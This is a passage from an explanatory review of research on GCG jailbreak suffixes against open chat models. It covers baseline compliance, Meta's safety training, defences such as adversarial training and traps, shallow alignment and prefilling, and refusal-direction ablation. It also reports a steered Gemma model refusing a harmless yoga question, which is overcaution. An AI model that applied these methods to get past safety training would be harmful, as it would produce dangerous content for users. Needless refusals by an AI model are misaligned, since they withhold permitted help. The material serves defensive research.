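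This result still needs confirmation, because Nguyen and colleagues ran the experiment once and did not check this judge against human labels. The gap reappeared with their third judge, a trained classifier, which gave converted shares of 4% for Llama-2-chat and 33% for Vicuna. HarmBench's human-checked classifier also supports a large gap, although it counts poor answers as successes.

### One response or many

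Llama-2-chat's baseline of zero is for one response per request. Nguyen and colleagues also sent each of the 50 requests to Llama-2-7B-chat 100 times with no suffix, using a common setting that makes responses vary randomly. By the strict criteria, the model gave at least one harmful answer to 50% of the requests. The figure was about 42% in an informal check by hand.

Repetition has this effect because small chances add up. If each response has an independent probability p of being harmful, the chance of at least one harmful answer in K attempts is

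1 − (1 − p)^K

With p at 1%, 100 attempts succeed about 63% of the time.

The no-attack baseline should allow as many responses per request as the attack does. Chouldechova and colleagues criticize an earlier comparison on Llama-2-13B-chat in which GCG succeeded on 31% of requests and another method on 89%. GCG was scored on one response per request, and the other method on the best of 392. HarmBench takes one response per request for both GCG and direct requests, so its baselines match the attack.

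Two models with a measured baseline compliance rate of zero can still differ in how likely they are to comply. One might have a 1% chance of complying with a request and the other a one-in-a-million chance, and both would almost certainly refuse in a single trial. The search would probably have to raise the chance of compliance much more on the second model.

### How much of the gap is baseline compliance

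On standard requests, GCG succeeds 53.5 percentage points more often on Mistral than on Llama-2-7B-chat. Without any attack, Mistral complies 46 points more often. Baseline compliance doesn't explain a full 46 points of the GCG gap, because the suffix would probably have worked on many of those requests even if Mistral had refused them without it.

To separate the two effects, we can keep Mistral's baseline and assume that GCG converted its refusals only as often as Llama-2-chat's. Mistral's ASR would then be 46 + 0.345 × 54, or about 65%, which is 30 points above Llama-2-chat's. If Mistral instead refused every direct request and GCG converted 78% of them, the gap would shrink from 53.5 points to 43, so baseline compliance would account for only about 10 points. The two calculations are equally valid, and they give a reasonable range of 10 to 30 points for the effect of baseline compliance.

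Baseline compliance explains about 10 to 30 points of Mistral's gap on standard requests, or roughly a fifth to just over half of it. For Vicuna 7B, it explains 3 to 14 of 55.5 points, at most a quarter. On contextual requests, it explains nearly all of the gap for the 7-billion-parameter models: 30 to 36 of Mistral's 37 points and 20 or 21 of Vicuna's 22. The contextual figures hold only if the suffix spoils few answers.

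Most of Vicuna's gap on standard requests, and a large part of Mistral's, must therefore come from how easily a suffix overcomes the model's refusals. A model can refuse most direct requests and still be vulnerable to GCG. Qwen 7B Chat refused 93% of direct standard requests, not much less than Llama-2-chat, yet GCG turned 78% of those refusals into compliance, more than twice the share for Llama-2-7B-chat.

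## What kind of safety training each family received

If two models refuse direct requests about equally often but a suffix works far more easily on one, their developers may have taught them to refuse in different ways. Some developers did no deliberate safety training, while others trained their models to imitate a safer one. Meta went much further with Llama-2-chat, putting it through repeated rounds of red teaming, in which people try to provoke harmful answers so that the developer can train against them.

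### How developers taught their models to refuse

Vicuna learned to refuse by imitating ChatGPT. It was trained on shared ChatGPT conversations, which presumably included some refusals. Meade and colleagues cite earlier work in which models learned to refuse harmful requests through fine-tuning on another model's responses.

According to Mazeika and colleagues, Mistral 7B Instruct was trained without specific safety measures, but it still refuses direct requests for the most egregious things.

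Meta gave Llama-2-chat far more safety training. According to Touvron and colleagues, annotators wrote prompts they thought would provoke unsafe answers, then wrote the safe and helpful answers the model should give. Their guidelines covered topics such as crime, hateful content and unqualified medical advice, and styles of attack such as role playing, false premises, misspelling and languages other than English. Meta stopped after a few thousand of these examples because the model's safe answers were already more detailed than the average annotator's.

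It then switched to preference optimization. Annotators wrote more adversarial prompts and chose the safest of the model's responses. In 35% of the safety comparisons both responses were unsafe, which suggests that the prompts were difficult. Meta used these choices to train a safety reward model, separate from the one for helpfulness. If r(x, y) is the score for response y to prompt x, training lowers the loss

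−log σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂) − m)

where y₁ is the response that annotators preferred, y₂ is the one they rejected, and σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a value between 0 and 1. The margin m is larger when annotators had a strong preference. The loss falls as the preferred response's score rises above the other's, so the reward model learns to score unsafe answers below safe ones.

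Meta used these scores to train five successive versions of the chat model, collecting new comparisons on the latest version along the way. At first it used only rejection sampling, in which the chat model generates several answers to a prompt and is then trained to imitate the one the reward model scores highest. Meta later added proximal policy optimization, a reinforcement learning algorithm that repeatedly adjusts the model based on the scores its new answers receive.

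The last technique was context distillation. A model answers more safely when an instruction to be safe and responsible comes before the prompt, so Meta generated answers with such an instruction, then fine-tuned the model to give the same answers without it. Meta kept a new answer only if the safety reward model scored it higher than the original. *Keeping LLMs Aligned After Fine-tuning* (2024) points out that Meta also evaluated Llama-2-chat with a safety prompt, which it later released as the default system prompt.

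Meta released Llama 2 in July 2023, the same month the GCG paper appeared, so it could hardly have trained the model against GCG suffixes. Any resistance Llama-2-chat has to them is a by-product of training against prompts that people wrote.

Llama-3's training also combined imitation with preference optimization. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* describes several rounds for the Llama 3.1 models, each with supervised fine-tuning followed by direct preference optimization. Llama-3 was the most resistant of three models that Du, Fang and colleagues (2026) attacked with GCG in *TrapSuffix*, using the same 100 requests and the same judge. GCG succeeded on 71% of requests to Vicuna-13B v1.5, 28% to Qwen2.5-7B and 7% to Llama-3-8B. But a suffix search that uses simulated annealing, which makes partly random changes instead of following gradients, succeeded on 85% of requests to the same Llama-3 model.

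Meade and colleagues report that Google used reinforcement learning from human feedback or direct preference optimization to train Gemma for safety. Their study is also the main source of GCG results for Gemma.

### Two chat models built on the same weights

Vicuna v1.5 and Llama-2-chat share their pretrained weights, so comparing them helps show the effect of what LMSYS and Meta did afterwards. However, the large gap in attack success between them doesn't show which part of the later training matters. Llama-2-chat was trained with human-written safety examples, a safety reward model, several rounds of preference optimization and context distillation, and Vicuna with none of these. The two models were also trained on different requests, and they differ in refusal wording and chat template. Llama-2-chat's original default system prompt also includes an instruction to answer safely, which Vicuna's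 does not.

A better experiment would change fewer things at once. Meade and colleagues came closer to this by training their own models from the Llama 2 base model.

### Thirteen models and 63 suffixes

Meade and colleagues tested whether suffixes that work on one model also work on others, using 13 open-weight chat models. Six of these had safety training through preference optimization: two sizes of Llama-2-chat, two sizes of Gemma, and two versions of Starling, a 7-billion-parameter model built from the chat model OpenChat 3.5. The other seven, including Vicuna, Koala and OpenChat itself, had no such training.

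The researchers optimized universal suffixes on single models and on groups of models, including four extra models they trained themselves. They ran the search three times for each of these 21 targets, which gave 63 suffixes. Every search used the same 25 AdvBench requests, chosen at random from a set of 50 that another team had picked for variety. Each search stopped when the target loss fell below a threshold or after 24 hours.

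The researchers used Llama Guard, a model Meta trained to recognize harmful content, to judge the responses, and reported the gain over baseline. They also ran each search three times, which showed how much the result depends on chance.

The new tests started with suffixes optimized on Vicuna, either alone or together with Guanaco, a similar model. Zou and colleagues had found that suffixes optimized this way also worked on other models. The mean gain was zero on Llama-2-7B-chat, Gemma-7B and one of the Starling models. Some of the suffixes worked on models without preference optimization for safety, though not on OpenChat.

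Optimizing directly on the resistant models helped surprisingly little. On Llama-2-13B-chat, the mean gain across the three suffixes was 4 percentage points. Two of the suffixes drew no harmful responses to the 25 requests, even after 24 hours, so the third must have worked on three requests, a gain of 12 points, to produce that mean.

Suffixes for one size of Llama-2-chat also failed on the other size. The searches seem to have found weaknesses specific to one set of weights rather than shared by the whole family.

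The fine-tuned models were much easier to attack. On Vicuna-7B and three models that the researchers had fine-tuned from the Llama 2 base model, GCG reached high gains within the first few steps. For four fine-tuned models, the suffixes worked better on 25 new AdvBench requests than on the 25 used in the search. They also worked on requests for hate speech and on controversial subjects, which the search had not included, so one suffix can apparently undo many different refusals in such a model.

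Despite the 4-point gain, universal suffixes do sometimes work on Llama-2-chat. In a separate test, Meade and colleagues tried to reproduce the original GCG results, using phrase matching as the judge and a random selection of AdvBench requests. Their three suffixes for Llama-2-7B-chat succeeded on 50% of the training requests on average, and the best reached 84.6%. For Vicuna-7B, the average was 88.5%. On 100 new requests, the averages were 38% for Llama-2 and 76% for Vicuna. Phrase matching probably inflates all of these rates, but the gap between the two models remains. Success rates also varied widely across the three Llama-2 suffixes, with a standard deviation of 30 points on the training requests. That may be one reason published rates for universal suffixes on this model disagree so much.

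The evidence on Gemma is less clear. Suffixes optimized on other models failed on Gemma-7B, but Gemma uses a different token vocabulary from Vicuna, which may make transfer harder. Meade and colleagues also print an example of a suffix optimized on Gemma-7B itself that got the model to comply, so a direct search can succeed. But the Gemma models ran without a system prompt, so a safety prompt cannot explain their resistance.

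### A model that copies Llama-2-chat's answers

Meade and colleagues tested how much of Llama-2-chat's resistance carries over to a model trained on its answers. They had Llama-2-7B-chat answer user prompts from ShareGPT, a collection of shared ChatGPT conversations, then fine-tuned the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 base model on those answers. They call the resulting model DistilLlama2-7B.

Without a suffix, the copy behaved almost exactly like the original, Llama-2-7B-chat. Averaged over five sets of harmful requests, the copy responded harmfully to 0.2%, which reflects a single harmful response, and the original to 0.0%. Yet GCG reached high gains on the copy within a few steps, while it progressed slowly on the original, where the mean gain stayed low.

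This control rules out more explanations than the comparison with Vicuna does. The copy started from the same pretrained weights as Llama-2-7B-chat and has almost the same compliance rate on direct requests. The researchers trained it with Llama 2's chat template and system prompt, so those are unlikely to explain the difference either. Its refusals are probably worded similarly too, because it learned them from Llama-2-chat. That leaves a difference in the weights that doesn't show up when someone directly asks for something harmful.

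Two other models from the same base support this. Meade and colleagues fine-tuned Saferpaca-7B on 20,000 ordinary instructions plus 2,000 safety examples, and SelfAlign-7B on examples that a language model had generated from a few written guidelines. The models responded harmfully to 2.1% and 4.8% of direct requests, respectively, but GCG quickly overcame both. Meade and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning can teach a model to refuse without making it much more resistant to attacks.

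The paper attributes the difference to preference optimization, but its control doesn't isolate that cause, because DistilLlama2-7B and Llama-2-7B-chat also learned from different prompts. ShareGPT prompts come from ordinary users, most of whom want help with something harmless. Meta's annotators deliberately wrote prompts to break the model, in many styles, and did so again as the model improved. Because DistilLlama2-7B was trained to copy Llama-2-chat on ordinary conversations, it had little chance to learn how Llama-2-chat responds to unusual or hostile input.

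The amount of safety training also differs. Touvron and colleagues trained six versions of a model with between zero and about 100,000 safety samples, keeping the same roughly 900,000 helpfulness samples in each. With more safety data, the average safety score rose and very unsafe responses gradually disappeared. These scores came from Meta's own safety reward model, not from GCG attacks. But GCG searches for suffixes that trigger rare failures, so the number of difficult examples might matter as much as the training algorithm.

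The smaller Llama-2-chat models were also trained partly by imitation. Meta did rejection sampling only with the 70-billion-parameter model, then fine-tuned the 7B and 13B models on the selected answers. Much of the smaller models' safety training was therefore supervised fine-tuning on another model's output, the same basic method that produced the vulnerable copy. However, those answers had passed through a reward model, and many responded to adversarial prompts. If the smaller models' resistance comes from these differences in the data, the choice of examples matters more than whether the training step counts as preference optimization.

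Fine-tuning the base model on Llama-2-chat's answers to Meta's adversarial prompts could separate these explanations. If GCG still jailbroke the fine-tuned model within a few steps, the case that preference optimization explains Llama-2-chat's resistance would be much stronger.

### Preference optimization without resistance to GCG

HarmBench includes several models that went through preference optimization, and GCG succeeds on most of them. The table gives success rates on standard requests for models with different kinds of training. The training descriptions come from Mazeika and colleagues, except for those of Llama-2-chat and Vicuna, which come from Meta and LMSYS respectively.

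| Model | Training relevant to safety | Direct request (%) | Individual suffix (%) | Universal suffix (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B-chat | Safety examples, preference optimization for safety, context distillation | 0.0 | 34.5 | 20.0 |
| Baichuan 2 7B | Filtered pretraining data, red teaming, reinforcement learning for harmlessness | 14.0 | 80.5 | 62.8 |
| Baichuan 2 13B | Same as the 7B model | 12.5 | 87.0 | 74.0 |
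| Starling 7B | Reinforcement learning for helpfulness and harmlessness | 65.0 | 89.0 | 81.3 |
| OpenChat 3.5 | No specific safety measures | 50.5 | 85.5 | 70.8 |
| Zephyr 7B | Preference optimization for helpfulness only | 83.0 | 90.5 | 82.7 |
| Vicuna 7B | Imitation of ChatGPT | 21.5 | 90.0 | 85.2 |
| R2D2 | Adversarial training against GCG | 1.0 | 0.0 | 0.5 |

Baichuan 2 is the most important counterexample. Its training, as described, was much like Llama-2-chat's, with red teaming and a reward model for harmlessness, and it refuses about 86% of standard requests when asked directly. But GCG with individual suffixes succeeded on 80.5% of standard requests and 83% of contextual ones for the 7B model, far more often than on Llama-2-7B-chat. On standard requests, little of this success came from requests the 7B model would have complied with anyway, since GCG succeeded on at least 77% of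 those it refused without an attack.

Universal suffixes give the same ranking on standard requests, but the order reverses on contextual requests, where they succeed 36.3% of the time against Baichuan 2 7B and 43.0% against Llama-2-7B-chat. Baichuan 2 complied with 45% of the contextual requests when asked directly, so the suffix probably spoiled some of its answers.

Zephyr is a weaker counterexample because its developers used direct preference optimization only to make the model more helpful, and nothing in that stage rewarded refusals. The results show that the method alone doesn't protect a model, but they don't contradict Meade and colleagues, whose claim is about preference optimization for safety.

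Starling is harder to reconcile with that claim because the two studies got very different results for it. Meade and colleagues found it to be one of the resistant models, but in HarmBench, GCG succeeded against it on 89% of standard requests with individual suffixes and 81.3% with universal ones.

The difference appears even without an attack. The Starling model tested in HarmBench complied with 65% of direct standard requests, while the two versions that Meade and colleagues tested responded harmfully to 1% and 3% on average. OpenChat's rate was 50.5% in HarmBench and 2.2% in the other study. The studies also used different requests and judges, but that can't explain much of the gap, since Vicuna-7B's rates were fairly close at 21.5% and 12%.

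System prompts are a more likely reason. Meade and colleagues ran Starling and OpenChat with Llama 2's safety prompt, which asks the model not to include harmful, unethical or illegal content. They ran Vicuna with its usual prompt, which mentions only helpfulness. Part of the resistance they attributed to Starling's training may therefore have come from the system prompt. OpenChat's results fit this explanation, because suffixes from other models failed on it even though it had no preference optimization for safety.

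Starling's developers applied reinforcement learning to OpenChat 3.5, so comparing the two models also gives a rough measure of that training's effect. In HarmBench, Starling complied with more direct requests than OpenChat, and GCG succeeded on slightly more requests too. The comparison is rough because HarmBench used a later OpenChat release, which may not be the exact version behind Starling. The results show no sign that reinforcement learning with a reward based partly on harmlessness made the model harder to attack.

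Preference optimization is not enough to make a model resistant to GCG. The content of the training probably matters more than the name of the method. Mazeika and colleagues found that misinformation requests succeeded most often on Llama 2, while requests about chemical and biological weapons or drugs succeeded most often on Baichuan 2 and Starling. They suggest that the training data strongly influences which harms are hardest to elicit.

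### Training against the attack itself

R2D2 shows that preference optimization isn't necessary either. Mazeika and colleagues built it by adversarially training the Mistral 7B base model, using GCG to generate the attacks. They report that earlier adversarial training on a fixed set of harmful prompts had given poor results. A fixed set doesn't adapt as the model improves, but running GCG from scratch at every training step would be far too slow, because generating a single suffix for a 7-billion-parameter model took about 20 minutes.

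The adversarial training used a pool of 180 attack prompts, which GCG gradually improved. Each training step drew eight prompts from the pool, ran five steps of GCG on each against the current model, updated the model to resist them, and returned them to the pool. Every 50 updates, a fifth of the pool was reset to keep the attacks varied. Training took 500 updates and 16 hours on eight high-end graphics processors.

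Two losses taught the model to resist. The first pushes it away from the target phrase, and the second pushes it toward a fixed refusal:

L_away = −log(1 − p(target phrase | attack prompt))

L_toward = −log p(refusal | attack prompt)

The away loss grows as the target phrase becomes more likely, so it directly opposes GCG's objective. Both losses mainly affect how the reply begins. A third loss, from ordinary supervised fine-tuning on conversations, kept the model useful for other tasks.

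Mazeika and colleagues report GCG success rates across all of HarmBench's text requests of 5.9% for R2D2, 31.8% for Llama-2-7B-chat and 30.2% for the 13B version. Their detailed results differ slightly, at 5.5%, 32.5% and 30.0%. On standard requests, none of the 200 individual suffixes worked on R2D2. GCG also failed to reach a low target loss on R2D2, though it could on Zephyr, which has the same base model and much the same fine-tuning.

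R2D2's protection is narrower than Llama-2-chat's. PAIR and TAP, two other attacks in HarmBench, use a language model to repeatedly rewrite the request in ordinary language. They succeeded on 48.0% and 60.8% of requests to R2D2, but only 9.3% each to Llama-2-7B-chat. Training on GCG suffixes mostly protects against similar attacks, while Meta's training on human-written prompts seems to give some protection against both suffixes and rewritten requests. So Llama-2-chat probably resists GCG for a different reason than R2D2 does. R2D2 also scored lower than Mistral 7B Instruct on a test of general conversational ability, with 6.0 against 6.5.

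*MART* (2023) describes a form of adversarial training closer to Meta's. The method automatically generates new adversarial prompts over several rounds and uses two reward models, one for safety and one for helpfulness, to select the target model's best responses. The target model then trains on those responses through supervised fine-tuning. Like the training of the smaller Llama-2-chat models, the method relies on difficult prompts and careful selection, even though the training step is imitation.

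Du and colleagues (2026) instead propose a defence designed to mislead the search. They choose 100 rare pieces of text as traps, then fine-tune a small add-on to the model's weights. The training gives suffixes that contain a trap a lower target loss than similar suffixes without one, and it shapes the gradient so that GCG's estimates favour trap tokens. It also makes the model less likely to give a harmful answer when a trap is present. A search that follows the target loss should then either get stuck on a useless suffix or succeed with one that contains a recognizable trap.

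With this training, the reported GCG success rate fell from 71% to 5% on Vicuna-13B, from 28% to zero on Qwen2.5-7B and from 7% to zero on Llama-3-8B. These rates can understate how often GCG produced harmful responses, because Du and colleagues count a successful attack as defended if the suffix contains a trap. Across the three models, GCG produced nine harmful responses in 300 attempts, and they could trace four of them. Even with the traced responses included, the success rate fell from 35% before the training to 3% after it.

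Tracing accounts for much more of the result against some other attacks. One attack designed to produce transferable suffixes still got 91 harmful responses in 300 attempts, down from 208, but its reported success rate is zero because all 91 suffixes contained traps. The average reported rate over all five attacks is about 1%, not below 0.01% as Du and colleagues state in their summary. They also took the harmful requests for training from JailbreakBench, the same set of 100 they used to test the defence, so the results may be worse on unfamiliar requests.

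A defence that misleads the search may leave working suffixes for a different search to find. Du and colleagues partly addressed this by giving the attacker a list of the traps to avoid. GCG still failed on all 25 requests, even when the attacker knew every trap. However, they ran this test only on Qwen2.5-7B, where GCG had succeeded on only 28% of requests before the defence.

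## How far into the response the safety training reaches

Two models can refuse the same requests and still differ in how much of a response their safety training affects. Training might change only the opening words, or it might also make harmful content unlikely later on, so that the model stops even after it has begun to comply. Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, argue that current safety training mostly changes only the opening words, which they call shallow safety alignment. If they are right, a suffix can often succeed just by getting the model past its opening refusal, which is what GCG's target phrase is for.

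### Measuring the change at each position

Qi and colleagues compared two chat models, Llama-2-7B-chat and Gemma-7B, with the base models they came from. They took the 330 harmful requests in HEx-PHI, a benchmark that covers 11 kinds of harm, and had a jailbroken version of GPT-3.5 write a harmful answer to each. They then gave the chat model and its base model the request and the first k − 1 tokens of the harmful answer, and compared their predictions for token k. The measure is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

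D(k) = Σ p(v) log [p(v) / q(v)]

Here p(v) is the probability that the chat model gives to token v at position k, q(v) is the base model's probability for the same token, and the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. The divergence is zero if the two models make the same prediction, and it grows as their predictions differ more.

In an invented example, only two tokens are possible, one that refuses and one that complies. If the base model refuses with a probability of 5% and the chat model with 99%, the divergence is about 2.9 (using natural logarithms). If the probabilities later in the answer are 50% and 60%, the divergence is only 0.02.

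For both Llama 2 and Gemma, the chat model's next-token predictions diverge from the base model's much more over the first few tokens of a harmful answer than later on. Once the answer is under way, the chat model predicts the next token much as its base model would.

A second experiment shows why changing the opening might be enough to make a model look safe. The Llama 2 base model gave harmful answers to 68.6% of the requests and the Gemma base model to 85.4%. When Qi and colleagues started each response with "I apologize, but I cannot", the rates fell to 2.1% and 1.0%. Neither base model had any safety training, but both had learned from ordinary text that a refusal is rarely followed by what was refused.

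Qi and colleagues suggest that the usual training methods encourage this shortcut. In supervised fine-tuning, people write the example responses, and nobody naturally writes one that begins with harmful instructions and then refuses. In reinforcement learning, the reward depends on responses the model itself produces. Once the model reliably opens with a refusal, it almost never produces a harmful opening, so it gets little training on what to do after one.

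The shortcut leaves a model open to prefilling, an attack in which someone with control of the model writes the first few tokens of its response. When given the first five tokens of a harmful answer, Llama-2-7B-chat gave a harmful response 42.1% of the time. The rate was 56.1% with 20 tokens and 57.0% with 40. The tests used no system prompt, and GPT-4 judged the responses, counting only those it gave the highest harmfulness score. Because the rate levels off well below 100%, the training may still have some effect deep into the response, though some continuations may have been too poor to earn the top score.

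### Training that reaches deeper

To test whether depth matters, Qi and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-chat to recover from a bad start. They built 256 examples, each with a harmful request, a harmful answer and a refusal, and trained the model to lower the loss

−log p(refusal | request, first k tokens of the harmful answer)

Half the time k was zero, which made the example an ordinary refusal. Otherwise k was a random number from 1 to 100, so the model had to switch from harmful content to a refusal mid-answer. The training also included harmless instructions with the model's original answers, to keep its other behaviour stable. On a test of general helpfulness, the model's win rate against an older OpenAI model fell only from 51.8% to 49.5%.

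The extra training raised the KL divergence at later positions, as intended. It also lowered the success of all three attacks tested. The third attack, in the last two rows of the table, samples many responses under different randomness settings and keeps the most harmful one.

| Attack | Requests | Success before (%) | Success after (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prefilling, 5 tokens | HEx-PHI | 42.1 | 2.8 |
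| Prefilling, 40 tokens | HEx-PHI | 57.0 | 4.5 |
| GCG, universal suffix | HEx-PHI | 36.5 | 18.4 |
| GCG, universal suffix | AdvBench | 65.6 | 19.0 |
| Repeated sampling | HEx-PHI | 54.9 | 11.3 |
| Repeated sampling | MaliciousInstruct | 84.3 | 1.0 |

The GCG figures come from suffixes optimized on 50 requests at once, with Llama 2's official system prompt in place. Some searches never converged, so Qi and colleagues ran ten for each model and averaged the three most successful. The figures are therefore closer to a worst case than to a typical run, which is partly why they exceed HarmBench's 20.0% for universal suffixes on the same model.

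Deeper safety training nearly eliminated successful prefilling attacks but only halved GCG's success rate on HEx-PHI. GCG suffixes therefore probably do more than produce an affirmative opening. The retrained model usually recovers from such an opening, so if that were the suffixes' only effect, the training should have reduced both attacks' success about equally.

The experiment also doesn't isolate the effect of depth. Half of the safety examples were ordinary refusals, so the training may have made the model's first refusal token more likely too. Training a second copy of the model on the same number of ordinary refusals, with no recovery examples, would separate the two effects. Qi and colleagues also acknowledge that attacks adapted to the new training might defeat it.

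Later work on deeper training has a similar limitation. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) compares standard direct preference optimization with a staged version, using a per-token measure of how strongly training suppresses unsafe responses. Between token positions 20 and 100, average suppression across three models rose from 3.3 to 9.0, and the models resisted prefilling better. But suppression also rose at nearly every other position, including the opening, so this training was both deeper and stronger.

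### Depth and strength

The depth of safety training doesn't explain the ranking of the model families very well. Qi and colleagues found that safety training was shallow in both Llama-2-chat and Gemma, yet Llama-2-chat resists GCG far better than Vicuna or Mistral does, and Gemma resisted suffixes transferred from other models. The researchers chose these two models partly because their safety training was more rigorous than that of most open models. Shallow training can explain why GCG works at all on a carefully trained model, but other models must be easier to attack for some further reason.

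One candidate is the strength of the refusal, meaning how improbable the affirmative opening is. Depth is the number of positions at which training makes harmful content less likely, while strength is how much less likely it becomes at a given position. The log probability of a harmful response h after a request x shows how the two combine:

log p(h | x) = log p(h₁ | x) + log p(h₂ | x, h₁) + …

Shallow training lowers only the first few terms, but it can lower them a little or a lot. In the earlier example, one model had a 1% chance of complying and the other had a one-in-a-million chance. If the whole difference lies in the first token, their training is equally shallow, but that token adds about 4.6 to the first model's target loss and 13.8 to the second's.

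The KL curves barely show this difference. If the base model refuses 5% of the time, as in the earlier example, the divergence at the first token is 2.91 for the first model and 3.00 for the second. The formula weights each token by the chat model's probability, so a token the model almost never produces contributes almost nothing. Two models could therefore have nearly identical curves and very different resistance to GCG.

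Results for R2D2, which Mazeika and colleagues trained against GCG, suggest that a strong refusal can be enough to resist the attack. R2D2's training mainly changed how the response begins, yet no individual suffix worked on HarmBench's standard requests. The model is unusual because its training kept the refusal strong even when a suffix was added. For other models, a strong refusal of the plain request helps only if it survives the suffix.

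Comparing Vicuna v1.5 with Llama-2-chat would be a good test of both ideas because they share a base model. If Llama-2-chat's safety training reaches further into the response, its KL divergence should remain higher than Vicuna's late in the answer. If its refusal is stronger, the two models should differ in initial target loss. Qi and colleagues did not measure Vicuna or Mistral, so their results leave both possibilities open.

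### A direction that controls refusal

Researchers have also looked inside models to see how a suffix prevents refusal. A model represents each token as a long list of numbers, called its activations, which change from layer to layer. *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (Arditi, Obeso and colleagues, 2024) found that one pattern in these numbers largely determines whether a chat model refuses.

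They ran each model on 128 harmful and 128 harmless instructions, then subtracted the average activations:

r = mean activation on harmful instructions − mean activation on harmless instructions

This gives one candidate for each layer and each chat-template token between the instruction and the response. The researchers kept the candidate that best controlled refusal on a separate set of instructions. Removing this component from the activations made models comply with harmful requests they had refused, and adding it made them refuse harmless ones. Gemma 7B, for example, declined to list the health benefits of yoga on the grounds that yoga could be dangerous.

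The result held for 13 chat models of 1.8 to 72 billion parameters from the Llama-2, Llama-3, Gemma, Qwen and Yi families. Some were safety-trained through preference optimization and others only through fine-tuning, so having such a direction doesn't distinguish resistant models from vulnerable ones. Arditi and colleagues did not test Vicuna or Mistral.

They then examined how a suffix affects the refusal direction in Qwen 1.8B Chat. They ran 128 harmful requests that the model refused, each one alone, with a working adversarial suffix, and with a random suffix of the same length. At the last token before the response, the direction was strongly present for the plain requests and for those with a random suffix. With the adversarial suffix it was much weaker, at about the level seen for harmless instructions.

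The change seems to come from the model's attention heads, the components that carry information from earlier tokens to later ones. The eight heads that contributed most to the refusal direction normally drew on the harmful instruction, but with the adversarial suffix in place, they drew on the suffix instead. Arditi and colleagues point out that this analysis covers only one suffix on one small model. They also cite an earlier study in which suffixes hardly changed a model's representation of harmfulness, which may be separate from its representation of refusal.

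*Robust LLM safeguarding via refusal feature adversarial training* (2024) provides better causal evidence. When the researchers took successful prompts from four attack methods and reset the refusal feature to roughly its value without the attack, the success rates of all four methods dropped sharply. The attacks therefore depended on suppressing this feature, and the suppression wasn't just a side effect of compliance.

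Deleting the refusal direction also lets us compare families without relying on GCG's search. Arditi and colleagues edited the weights so that the models could no longer represent the direction, then tested them on 159 of HarmBench's standard requests. With default system prompts, the edited Qwen 7B complied with 79.2% of requests and the edited Llama-2-7B-chat with only 22.6%. Without system prompts, Qwen complied with 74.8% and Llama-2 with 79.9%. The resistance that Llama-2-chat retained after losing its refusal direction depended almost entirely on the system prompt.

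### How suffixes capture attention

In *Universal Jailbreak Suffixes Are Strong Attention Hijackers*, Ben-Tov, Geva and Sharif (2025) studied the effect on attention with far more suffixes. They used GCG to produce 1,200 suffixes for Gemma-2-2B, each optimized for one request, and tested them on 741 harmful requests. They made 100 more each for Qwen2.5-1.5B and Llama-3.1-8B to check some of the results.

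The researchers first traced how a suffix takes effect. In 1,000 successful attacks on Gemma-2, they blocked the flow of information from the suffix to different parts of the text that follows it. Blocking the flow to the last chat-template tokens, just before the response, made nearly every attack fail, even when they forced the response to begin with "Sure". Copying the attention output at these tokens from a successful attack into a failed one usually made the failed attack succeed.

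The attack is therefore also shallow, in that most of its effect is in place before the model writes anything. But it does more than force an affirmative opening. Many suffixes made prefilling more effective, and blocking the same route usually stopped the attack even when the response already had an affirmative opening. This fits the experiment by Qi and colleagues, in which training the model to recover from bad openings reduced the success of prefilling much more than that of GCG.

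Ben-Tov and colleagues measured how much a suffix dominates the last template token with the score

dominance = (s · a) / (a · a)

where a is the total attention output at that token in a given layer, s is the part that comes from the suffix, and the dot is the dot product of two vectors. The scores of all the tokens in the prompt add up to 1. GCG suffixes scored about one and a half times as high as other kinds of added text, including handwritten jailbreaks, while the harmful request itself contributed very little. In the layer with the clearest relationship, the suffixes that dominated more also tended to work on more requests, with a correlation of 0.55.

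The template tokens may matter so much because models assess the conversation there. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) reports that inserting the marker for the assistant's turn partway through a harmful answer exposes a clear internal signal of harmfulness, which gets clearer as the answer goes on. The signal is much weaker at the tokens the model generates. After shallow training, the model thus still seems able to recognize harmful content well into an answer, even though that recognition has little effect on what it writes.

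Attention capture occurs in all three models that Ben-Tov and colleagues tested, but the suffixes succeeded more often on some models than on others. The table gives the average share of requests on which a suffix worked, first with standard GCG and then with a version that also encourages attention capture. The last column comes from a separate test on prompts chosen so that about 60% of the attacks initially succeeded. It gives the success rate after the researchers weakened the strongest 1% of attention contributions from the user's message.

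| Model | Standard GCG (%) | With capture encouraged (%) | Selected attacks with capture weakened (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 35.1 | 38.6 | 16.3 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 11.2 | 20.9 | 9.3 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 2.1 | 9.5 | 23.7 |

In the first column, a Gemma model ranks between Qwen2.5 and Llama-3.1. However, the Llama model is four times the size of the Gemma model, and the figures measure how well a suffix made for one request works on others, not how often GCG can break each model with a suffix made for the request being tested.

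Weakening capture cut the success rate by more than half on every model, so successful suffixes seem to rely on the same mechanism in all three. The families may differ in how easily the search finds a suffix that captures enough attention. The correlation between dominance and success can't confirm this, because it was measured across suffixes on one model, not across models.

Judging by the second column, this seems especially hard to achieve on Llama-3.1 with the standard objective. Encouraging capture multiplied the average by about 4.5 for Llama-3.1 but by only 1.1 for Qwen2.5. *AdvPrefix* (2024) reports an even larger effect from a different change of objective, which raised success on Llama-3 from around 10% to as high as 70%. A low GCG figure for Llama-3 therefore partly reflects the standard search's objective. Some of the gap may still be real, since Llama-3.1 remained well behind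 Qwen2.5 under the modified search.

### Removing the weights behind harmful answers

Preventing refusal is only half of a successful attack, because the model must also be able to write the harmful answer. *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism* describes an attempt to remove that ability directly. The researchers collected harmful answers from jailbroken versions of each model and gave every weight W the score

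I(W) = W × ∂L/∂W

where L is the negative log probability of the harmful answer. A strongly negative score means that setting the weight to zero should make the answer less likely. They pruned the weights with the most negative scores, meaning that they set them to zero, but spared any that were also important for ordinary tasks. This removed only about 0.0005% to 0.001% of all the weights.

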